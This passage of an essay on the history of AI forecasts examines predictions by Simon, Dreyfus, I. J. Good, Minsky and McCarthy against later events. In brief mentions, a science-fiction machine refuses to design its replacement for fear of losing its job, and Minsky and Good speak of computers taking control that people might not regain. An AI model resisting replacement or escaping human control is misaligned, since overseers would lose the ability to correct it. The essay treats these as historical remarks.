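Newell and Simon hoped that better heuristics would solve this problem and also work in other domains. Their General Problem Solver, which followed the Logic Theorist, compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference between them and searched for an action that would reduce it. It solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

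In 1962 John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who had worked on the program that learned to recognize letters, published a short paper called *Sophistication in Computers: A Disagreement*. Their main disagreement was over whether there are general methods that work on many kinds of problem, without someone devising a new method for each.

A stronger chess program is evidence of progress on translation, management and everything else if general methods exist and the program uses them. But if every skill needs its own method, a predicted date for the chess championship is no guide to when machines will master the others. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date for chess and still have completely different expectations about human-level intelligence.

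### How Deep Blue won

Chess programs improved mainly by searching more, and a technique called alpha-beta pruning helped by letting them skip replies that could not affect their choice of move. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering a second move. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen, the program can stop examining replies to that second move. Other replies might be even worse for the program, but the second move is already inferior to the first. Unlike limiting the search to a list of plausible moves, this shortcut never changes the result.

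If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> final positions instead of *b*<sup>*d*</sup> in a search of *d* half-moves, where *d* is even and every position has *b* legal moves. With 30 legal moves and a depth of six, that is about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million.

In the 1970s the strongest programs largely gave up choosing plausible moves and searched every move to a fixed depth. Engineers then built special hardware to search faster. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, compared with roughly five for Bernstein's program. At that speed it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, almost enough for a depth of 14, which by the formula takes 2 × 30<sup>7</sup>, or about 44 billion. In practice Deep Blue looked about 12 half-moves ahead, and much further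 in forcing lines. It also had a large store of opening moves, tables of solved endgames and a scoring formula that its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help.

Deep Blue did not play chess the way Kasparov did, and its method was useless for unrelated tasks such as drafting a sick-leave policy. It could not even play checkers. Its 1997 victory finally fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction but gave almost no support to their reason for making it. After that, few researchers treated strong chess as a sign that general intelligence was near.

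Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. This is some evidence on Selfridge and Kelly's question, because DeepMind gave it the rules of each game and no human strategy. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and all three games have fixed rules and clear outcomes.

### Dreyfus's criticism

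Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate research led by Newell and Simon. His report compared the two men to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries expecting to produce gold.

He saw the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. For example, he cited Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a geometry program and predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen.

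Dreyfus thought the cause was that people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot. The first is fringe consciousness, the vague awareness that lets a chess player notice that one side of the board looks weak without examining every piece. The second is picking out what is essential in a problem before solving it. The third is tolerating ambiguity, making a word only as precise as the occasion requires.

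Hubert Dreyfus's clearest argument uses the example of betting on a horse race. A sensible bettor looks at the horse's age, its record and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A computer that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus argued that people keep such facts at the edge of their attention until they need them.

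Dreyfus used this to work out which activities computers could master. He expected further progress in rote association and simple formal systems, such as elementary logic and checkers. He thought chess would yield "only to a small extent", though he accepted that in principle someone could calculate it completely. He believed that understanding language, solving riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns were beyond any digital computer. He therefore recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for example, a player would choose the promising part of the board and a machine would count out the variations.

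### Papert's reply

Papert worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, where Dreyfus then taught. His draft reply is angry and often funny. He dated it January 1968, two months after the deadline for a computer chess champion had passed.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, which beat him easily. A newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's phrase as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, and the phrase does read as a description. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near, and Papert asked where exactly it was if a program could cross a good part of it in two years.

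Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of publishing an article in 1962 that made the chess prediction look almost fulfilled. Papert pointed out that the article described rules that human players could follow to find winning combinations, and that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon had published a description of the existing chess programs as mediocre. Papert was right about this charge, though his defense doesn't support the prediction itself.

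His more lasting objections concern Dreyfus's reasoning. Human bettors also miss the fact about the goldenrod, so Dreyfus held the machine to a standard no person meets. When one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. He also ignored quantities, drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

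### What has held up

Dreyfus was right that the ten-year predictions would fail and that success with logic and games would not carry over to language and everyday judgment. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his work very prescient and think it could have improved the field if he had been less hostile to the people in it. His advice about cooperation between people and computers was also good for a time. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament where grandmasters with computers also competed.

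He was wrong about chess and about what digital computers can do in general. Language models now translate, answer riddles and handle ambiguous sentences, all of which he had said computers could not do. They make mistakes, but so do people, and Papert's point about the bettor applies here too.

Hubert Dreyfus's diagnosis was better than his conclusion. He thought that nobody could capture everyday understanding by writing down explicit facts and rules, and the systems that succeeded did not rely on them. He and Stuart Dreyfus later divided the field much as Good had in 1959, into a school that manipulated symbols and one that imitated networks of neurons. His 1965 report criticized the symbolic school, to which Newell and Simon belonged, while language models descend from the neural network school.

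Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus took this to rule out digital machines. Neural networks fit Shannon's description fairly well, but they run on digital computers, as long sequences of exact multiplications and additions. They also need far more capacity than anyone had in 1965. JOHNNIAC, the RAND computer that ran the Logic Theorist, had a main memory of about 164,000 bits, and the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 40 million times as much.

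## I. J. Good's changing dates for an ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, expected networks modelled on the brain to play a large part in the first really intelligent machine. Between 1958 and 1970 he gave four forecasts of when it would arrive, more than any other early forecaster with comparable knowledge of the subject.

### Four forecasts in twelve years

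In a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". His central guess was therefore the end of 1978, with a range from 1972 to the end of 1988. The range allows for the brain being ten years late but less than seven years early, which is sensible for a research project. It applied only if the brain came within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

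In his 1962 essay, Good gave 1978 as his guess for "when all this will come to pass". "All this" is ambiguous, because the preceding pages describe a machine that designs a better one, explosive progress in science, mass unemployment, and American and Russian machines that merge. The explosive progress is the fairest event to judge the prediction by, because most of the others depend on it.

The essay also estimated the project's cost, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, transcribes as 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars. That is about $500 million in 1962 dollars, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

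In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. Muehlhauser quotes the paper's predicted date as "c. 1994 ± 10".

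| Statement | Target | Date | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958, printed 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | End of 1978 (1972 to 1988), if within a century | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000, more probable than not | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years (14 to 34) |

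The forecasts in the table have different targets, so they do not show a steady postponement. The first two name the same year, 1978. The third, which predicts a machine within the century, is compatible with that date, and Good finished his first draft of that paper in April 1963, soon after the 1962 essay. Only the 1970 forecast is clearly a postponement, with a central date sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962.

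Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 or 2004, and no explosion in science began in 1978. The 1958 forecast is harder to judge because "really useful" is a low bar. By 1986 a program called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by working out the parts for customers' computer orders. R1 was useful, but nobody would call it an artificial brain, and Good had said that a mechanical brain would probably be useless until it was almost good enough to design its successor.

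Good's range of years applied only if a machine of the kind he meant arrived within a century, before the end of 2058. If one does arrive by then, the range was wrong. If none does, the range never applied, but he loses his bet that one would come within the century.

### Neurons, prices and speeds

In 1958 Good estimated that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had about five billion neurons and the whole brain ten billion. He gave each cortical neuron 20 to 80 dendrites, the branches that receive signals. In 1962 he raised the cortical estimate to ten billion, and in 1965 he returned to five billion, now with thousands of connections each. The modern count for the whole brain is 86 billion. His underestimate mattered less than it seems to, because if the capacity of electronics doubles every two years, building nine times as many artificial neurons takes only about six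 years longer.

His cost estimates were much less stable. In 1962 he gave a figure of $500 million for ten billion neurons, or five cents each. In the 1965 paper, he allowed $10 for each artificial neuron, two hundred times as much, which brought a whole brain to $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. His estimate was about 360 times that amount, yet he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within the century.

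Good did not say how fast the price of a neuron would fall, so a date can't be calculated from his figures alone. If the price had halved every two years, it would have fallen 360-fold in about 17 years, which gives 1982, though only for the hardware. Good never published a calculation like this, so his dates look like judgments rather than results derived from his numbers.

Good's predictions about speed were more accurate. In 1958 he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, so he was predicting parts that switch in about a billionth of a second. The fastest logic circuits came close to that around 1970. In 1965 he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million.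 Ordinary processors did not reach a billion until 2000.

Good saw that speed alone would not be enough, because the brain does so much at once. Suppose each of five billion neurons has a thousand connections and fires up to a thousand times a second. The connections then carry up to

5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second.

Matching the brain would take five million parts working at the same time, each handling 10<sup>9</sup> signals a second. This is an upper limit, because neurons usually fire far less often than the calculation assumes. Good did not present this calculation, but he reached much the same answer, guessing that only an "ultraparallel" machine with millions of units could match the brain's recall. He allowed that fewer units might be enough if they were reliable.

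This premise has held up very well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 graphics processors, each with thousands of arithmetic units. But Good imagined artificial neurons as physical objects that might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, with a connection growing stronger as its receiver became better tuned. In today's networks, the neurons are steps in a calculation and the connections are numbers in memory, so a price per artificial neuron no longer means much.

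### From a lizard to Newton

In 1958 Good also compared research with evolution. He argued that evolution had produced the brain but was wasteful and blind, whereas people could choose intelligently which designs to keep. Turing had made the same argument about his child machines. Good mentioned the obvious reply, that evolution had worked over an enormous time and a wide area. The comparison was partly right, since researchers got from the perceptron to language models in about sixty years. But much of that progress came from letting computers search blindly through settings for billions of weights, rather than from knowing in advance what a good brain needs.

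In 1962 Good again used evolution to decide which part of the work was hardest. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only the last million. He concluded that the main problem was to give a machine the inborn mental capacity of a small lizard, even though a lizard cannot play draughts. He thought a machine with the capacity of a human baby would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one with the capacity of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine Newton, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

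The first step contains an insight about how hard animal skills are to reproduce. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Good was wrong to expect machines to develop in the same order as animals. Samuel's program played checkers well, and language models learned to write essays, without first acquiring a lizard's abilities.

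Good's estimate of the cost of the last step, from baby to Newton, looks too low. He repeated it in 1965, when he thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would become ultraintelligent at double the cost. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models fell roughly in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computing used to train them. Doubling *C* therefore cuts the error by about 3 per cent, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by about 11 per cent. A small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in ability, so this doesn't refute Good, but it gives no reason to expect ultraintelligence at double the cost.

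Good raised a doubt about this step in a note. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well, and this could explain why people in general are not much more intelligent. He preferred simpler explanations, such as that a larger head would make its owner top-heavy.

### The intelligence explosion

People remember Good for a two-sentence argument in his 1965 paper. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

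The idea is older than this paper, although History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates it to the paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the IBM lecture, in which Good said that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be used to develop a better one. Good himself cited a page of his 1951 review of Hartree. Also in 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", though he was describing how they might learn, not how they might design each other.

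B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought Bowden had overlooked that it could lead to more intelligent machines. A science fiction story raised another difficulty, that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement for fear of losing its job. Good suggested letting the machine improve itself instead.

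The first half of his argument is sound, given the definition. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the speed of later progress depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor. If each new machine needs half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3 and so on, and all later generations arrive within two years. If instead each improvement takes twice as much work as the last and each machine works only one and a half times as fast, the times are 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Both cases are consistent with Good's definition.

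In a note printed after the 1962 essay, one of the book's editors raised a similar doubt, suggesting that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one. A drug trial is a better example, because even a brilliant investigator has to wait to see whether the patients recover.

The IBM lecture also contained a premise that has clearly failed. Good thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the "critical size" at which the explosion begins, so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this period and give people time to adapt. But limited programs were earning money by the 1980s, and the period has lasted for decades.

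Good opened the 1965 paper by stating that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. To justify the expense, he took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". On those figures, spending a thousandth of a Keynes is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only one in a billion. But he had just conceded that the machine's value could be positive or negative. If it might do as much harm as good, the calculation cannot show whether to build it. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that late in life Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

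### The bet on partly random networks

In January 1958 Good guessed that machines built largely of partly random networks would have some very striking successes within twenty years. He defended the randomness in a lecture that December, arguing that a designer who plans every connection may rule out the arrangement the machine turns out to need. A large enough random network, he said, will contain every network anyone could require.

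Claude Shannon made nearly the opposite forecast in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He noted that simulated networks had at best a few thousand neurons, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion even if they were available. He thought the research was important in the long run but expected nothing spectacular "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in brain science.

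Shannon was right. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not do certain things, and funding for the field soon dwindled to almost nothing. For example, a single artificial neuron can't be made to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Suppose the inputs have weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and the neuron fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold *t*. It must not fire when neither input is active, so *t* can't be below zero. It must fire for each input alone, so *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are both greater than *t*. But then their sum is also greater than *t*, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are active.

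An extra layer of neurons between the inputs and the output removes this limitation, but that layer then needs a training method. Good had proposed that a connection should have a small chance of growing one step stronger whenever it contributed to a success, and of growing weaker if it went unused. This rule provides very little information about how to adjust each connection. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Every weight then gets its own correction after every example.

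By the late 1990s networks trained this way were reading the amounts on a good share of American bank cheques. Most researchers changed their minds in 2012, when a network with about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights won a contest to name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Good's twenty years had ended in 1978, so his bet succeeded about two decades late if judged by the cheque readers, or 34 years late if judged by the 2012 contest.

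In 1962 Good said that machine translation depended on a deep analysis of meaning. By 1965 he thought that a network could largely learn meaning for itself, much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics. Language models show that he was right about this as well as the eventual success, although rewards and punishments play a smaller part in their training than he expected.

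Even the argument for randomness has found some support. Modern networks have orderly wiring, but their weights start at random values. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that such a network often contains a smaller one, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its size, that can learn the task about as well when trained alone from the same starting values. A large random network seems to help because it contains a good small one, though nobody has found a quick way to identify the small one before training.

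### The machines he would have settled for

In 1962, Good thought that machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but he admitted that it might. People would then have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs only a little intelligence. These machines would transform research and trading. They would produce rough translations, and they would write music and poetry at great speed, most of it equally uninspired. If there was a ceiling, Good placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses.

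This describes what the public could use in the mid-2020s better than any of his dated forecasts. Even the complaint about the writing is roughly right. In a 2025 experiment, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and language models to imitate the prose of well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the people's work when the models had only instructions and examples. Their preference reversed after the researchers trained a model further on a single author's books, so dullness was not a fixed limit of the models.

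Good expected retrieval to be the strong point, but language models have been less reliable at it than he hoped. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. When a language model cannot find a document, it may produce a plausible substitute instead of returning nothing, as a filing system would.

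In mathematics, by contrast, machines have gone well past a modicum of intelligence, so any ceiling is higher than the one Good described. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and the proof that GPT-5.2 produced the following January was new.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

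Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that improve machines, and by 2026 there were examples. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to run one of the calculations used in training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-5.3-Codex team had used early versions of the model to find faults in the model's training and to help manage its release. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for the time saved.

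A small experiment by Andrej Karpathy in March 2026 comes closer to what Good imagined. He left an AI agent for about two days to improve the program that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But Karpathy chose the goal and the measure, and the agent could test each idea in minutes, which nobody can do with a model that takes months to train.

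Controlled trials are rarer, and they concern programming in general. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected the tools to save time, but took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. In a larger trial that METR reported on in February 2026, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They also probably understated the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, rather than risk having to work without AI.

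Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor. Suppose programming takes half the time of a project, and choosing experiments and waiting for their results takes the other half. A machine that programs ten times as fast cuts the project's total time to 55 per cent of what it was, which makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double its speed. For research to accelerate much more than that, machines would also have to choose better experiments or learn as much from fewer of them.

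## Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and a disputed quotation

Marvin Minsky, who led artificial intelligence research at MIT, made two well-documented forecasts in the 1960s. He is better known for a third, which a magazine attributed to him in 1970 but he denied making.

### What Minsky said in 1961 and 1967

At the 1958 conference in Teddington where McCarthy presented his advice taker, Minsky was hopeful but vague. According to TIME's *Machines with Experience*, he saw nothing special about intelligence or creativity, and expected machines to acquire more of both as people built them for harder tasks. He half joked that the first intelligent machines might refuse to admit they were machines, and that the really intelligent ones, which would know better, would come much later.

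In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. Muehlhauser also reprints part of a panel discussion from that year, in which Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a computer from 1954, could read printed letters faster than a person. He thought it might eventually read handwriting faster too. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, called these nice bets and asked, "Will I live so long?" By the time Pierce died in 2002, newer computers were reading handwritten bank cheques.

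Minsky made his firmest forecast in a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation. He was convinced that within a generation very little intellectual work would lie outside "the machine's realm", and that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved".

### The article in Life

On 20 November 1970 the American magazine Life published Brad Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Darrach, a journalist, wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease cars, get into fights and "play office politics". It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

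Minsky denied saying this. Daniel Crevier writes in his 1993 history of the field that Minsky denied it vehemently as soon as he saw the article, and issued a letter denouncing it. Pamela McCorduck, another historian, mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser, who collected these accounts, was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016, so it is unclear whether Minsky denied the whole passage or mainly the dates.

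Bert Raphael, one of the researchers in charge of Shakey, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that Darrach never saw the robot work, because the team was changing computers throughout his visits. In the article, however, Darrach describes a demonstration at length and says he got gooseflesh as the robot pushed a ramp up to a platform, climbed it and knocked off a block.

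*Research and Applications*, a 1971 report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, supports Raphael's account of the computers. They wrote that from late 1969 until early 1971 they had mainly been assembling new hardware and designing new software. Raphael is hardly an independent witness, but he and his colleagues wrote the report to account to a sponsor for their work, not to answer a magazine. The robot did perform the feat with the ramp, however, and *1967*, an illustrated history of the robot, reproduces photographs of the feat from 7 October 1969. Darrach may have turned pictures or a scientist's description into an eyewitness account, though this is only a guess.

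He was certainly careless. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a chess program from MIT would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but no program won even a master's rating until 1977.

There are still some reasons to believe the quotation. Raphael worked in California and could not have known what Minsky said to Darrach about his timetable. Darrach also reported that other researchers found the timetable somewhat wishful and that many told him "give us 15 years". A reporter who had invented a forecast would have little reason to weaken it. Minsky's later account of his own views is not entirely convincing either. In the 1997 interview he said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to 400 years, which is hard to reconcile with his conviction in 1967 that a generation would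 be enough. But if Crevier is right, Minsky denied the quotation immediately, so his denial does not depend on a memory from decades later.

The article itself gives a reason to doubt the quotation. Darrach reports that Minsky and Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. It would be odd for Minsky to plan two years of work on nursery rhymes if he expected a machine to read Shakespeare in as little as three.

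Nobody can settle the matter without Darrach's notes. Life attributed the forecast to Minsky and he denied it, so it is not safe to cite it as his or to use it in an average of early predictions. The "15 years" is even less usable, because Darrach doesn't say who gave that answer, how many people he asked or what he asked them.

### What Shakey could do

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range finder, bump detectors and a radio link to a computer in another room. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues explain in *Shakey* (2017) that it had no arm and worked in half a dozen rooms containing large blocks. The researchers painted the blocks so that the low-resolution camera could pick out their edges. They also used dark baseboards to correct errors in the robot's estimated position. Darrach got this detail more or less right.

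The robot's second control system, which the team built after 1969, could make plans. A user typed an instruction in English, such as to block a certain doorway with a certain box, and a program translated it into logic. The planner, STRIPS, had a description of each action the robot could take, which listed what had to be true beforehand, what would stop being true and what would become true. To go through a doorway, for example, the robot had to be next to it and the doorway had to be clear. Afterwards the program deleted the statement that the robot was in the first room and added that it was in the second.

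STRIPS searched for an action that would achieve the goal, then for actions that would make that one possible. If the robot started two rooms away from the box, the plan had five steps. The robot went to the first doorway, passed through it, crossed to the next, passed through that and pushed the box into place. STRIPS could store the plan in a general form and reuse it with other rooms and boxes. A separate program monitored each step and could make a new plan if something went wrong.

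The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* describes the machine as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions, but not a practical tool. Darrach wrote that, with the right devices and basic instructions, Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks and bridging crevices. Its initial model of the world consisted of 170 logical statements, mostly about seven rooms and three boxes. Raphael and colleagues told the program to assume that the robot would never meet a new object except in one room, whose contents were unknown, whereas every object on the moon would have been new.

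Edward Feigenbaum, another early AI researcher, thinks Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total. At four miles an hour, the speed Darrach gives for its trip down the corridor, it would have covered that distance in under ten minutes. SRI had imagined such a robot working far from a laboratory before Darrach did. *1967* reprints SRI's 1965 funding proposal, whose long-range goal for 1970 to 1980 was a machine that could gather information in a hostile environment.

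### Five to 500 years

John McCarthy founded a separate laboratory at Stanford University in 1963. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who later worked there, wrote in 1988 that its "then-plausible goal" was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This is a colleague's later account of an aim, and McCarthy may never have promised to achieve it. If he did expect such a machine by 1973, he was wrong.

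By 1974 McCarthy thought that nobody could estimate when machine intelligence would arrive, because the work still needed conceptual breakthroughs. Three years later he told a reporter that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and between five and 500 years. In 1978 he reportedly gave the same range for domestic robots. He probably meant that nobody knew, since he used the same range for both.

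In a draft encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1978) wrote that no existing program had any general view of the world, or of actions and events. Until someone made a breakthrough there, he wrote, human-level intelligence outside narrow domains was "far off". He also complained that changing what a program did was like educating people by brain surgery, because the programmer had to understand the whole program and alter it in several places. Twenty years earlier, he had proposed the advice taker to avoid this problem. The draft also shows that the forecast in Life was wrong, whoever made it, since its eight years ran out in November 1978.

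Counted from 1977, McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477. It told a listener that he thought the goal possible and did not expect it within five years. It did not say how likely any part of the range was, and this makes an enormous difference. If every year from 1982 to 2477 is equally likely, the chance of success by 2027 is

(50 − 5) / (500 − 5) ≈ 9 per cent.

But someone who has no idea how hard a problem is might think it equally likely to take five to 50 years or 50 to 500, which would put the chance by 2027 at 50 per cent. The chance within the first 15 years is about 2 per cent on the earlier assumption and 24 per cent on this one. A government deciding in 1977 whether to prepare for such machines would have needed to know which assumption McCarthy meant.

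Once 1982 had passed without an intelligent machine, nothing could prove the range wrong for almost five centuries. It was still a better answer than "a decade", because it discouraged listeners from planning around a date.

### How the forecasts changed in the retelling

American Heritage (2001) quotes Minsky's 1967 forecast and then says that he was "cocky enough to add" that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". In Life, Minsky is supposed to have said that if computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". That remark has no date and depends on computers taking control. If it is where the magazine's version came from, somebody turned a warning into a ten-year forecast. (The same passage gives Simon's 1960 prediction about "any work that a man can do" a deadline of 1985 instead of 1980.)

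Mistakes of this kind still appear online. *This week in The History of AI* repeats the three-to-eight-year quotation and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, meanwhile, mentions the Life article's description of the "first electronic person" as a sign of public interest in the project.

Minsky was too optimistic with or without the Life quotation, but the quotation makes him look far worse. Suppose that machines reach human level in 2030. A forecast of 30 years made in 1967 would have been too short by a factor of about two. A forecast of eight years made in 1970 would have been too short by a factor of seven and a half, and a forecast of three years by a factor of twenty. Anyone who uses the Life version to show how badly experts predict AI is relying on a much larger error than Minsky made in his own book.

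### Scoring the two forecasts

At Teddington, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that machines would ever be bright enough to search a mass of literature and extract what was relevant, and explained that by "ever" he meant the next two or three decades. Minsky did not define "our lifetime", "a generation" or "substantially solved", so whether his predictions came true depends partly on how a reader defines those terms.

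| Statement | Reading | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961: machines may surpass people | Minsky's own lifetime | January 2016 | Not met |
| 1961: machines may surpass people | A 20-year-old listener who lives to 90 | About 2031 | Open |
| 1967: AI substantially solved | A generation of 25 years | 1992 | Not met |
| 1967: AI substantially solved | A generation of 30 years | 1997 | Not met |
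| 1967: AI substantially solved | A working life of 45 years | 2012 | Not met |

Minsky's 1961 statement can't strictly be wrong, because he said only that machines "may" surpass people. If he was predicting that this would happen in his lifetime, he was wrong. If he meant a longer period, the question is still open. The claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived don't settle it, because a machine can match people without surpassing them.

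Whether the 1967 forecast came true depends less on the choice of deadline than on the meaning of "substantially solved". In 1967 Minsky had already listed game playing, abstract mathematics and simple language as "the beginnings", so he must have expected much more than a specialised program for each subject. In 1997 no machine could discuss whatever a user brought up, or reliably say what was in an ordinary photograph. The forecast fares better on a generous reading, in which a field is within "the machine's realm" once some program does something useful in it. By 1997 that would cover chess, medical diagnosis, rough translation and much else. Minsky had become more cautious long before then, and American Heritage quotes him in 1982 calling AI one of the hardest problems "science has ever undertaken".

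A stricter reader would require machines to do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person. No machine could do this even by 2012, the latest deadline, and people still disagree about whether any can now. The first half of the forecast, that little intellectual work would be beyond machines, became reasonable after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, since language models can do something useful in almost every intellectual field. That was 55 years after Minsky's book, or 25 years late if a generation is 30 years.

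## Expert surveys from the 1960s to 2026

A survey can record the views of people who expected slow progress and never wrote about it, which a collection of famous forecasts misses. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and that the sceptics may have had less reason than Simon or Minsky to give one.

### The Air Force estimate

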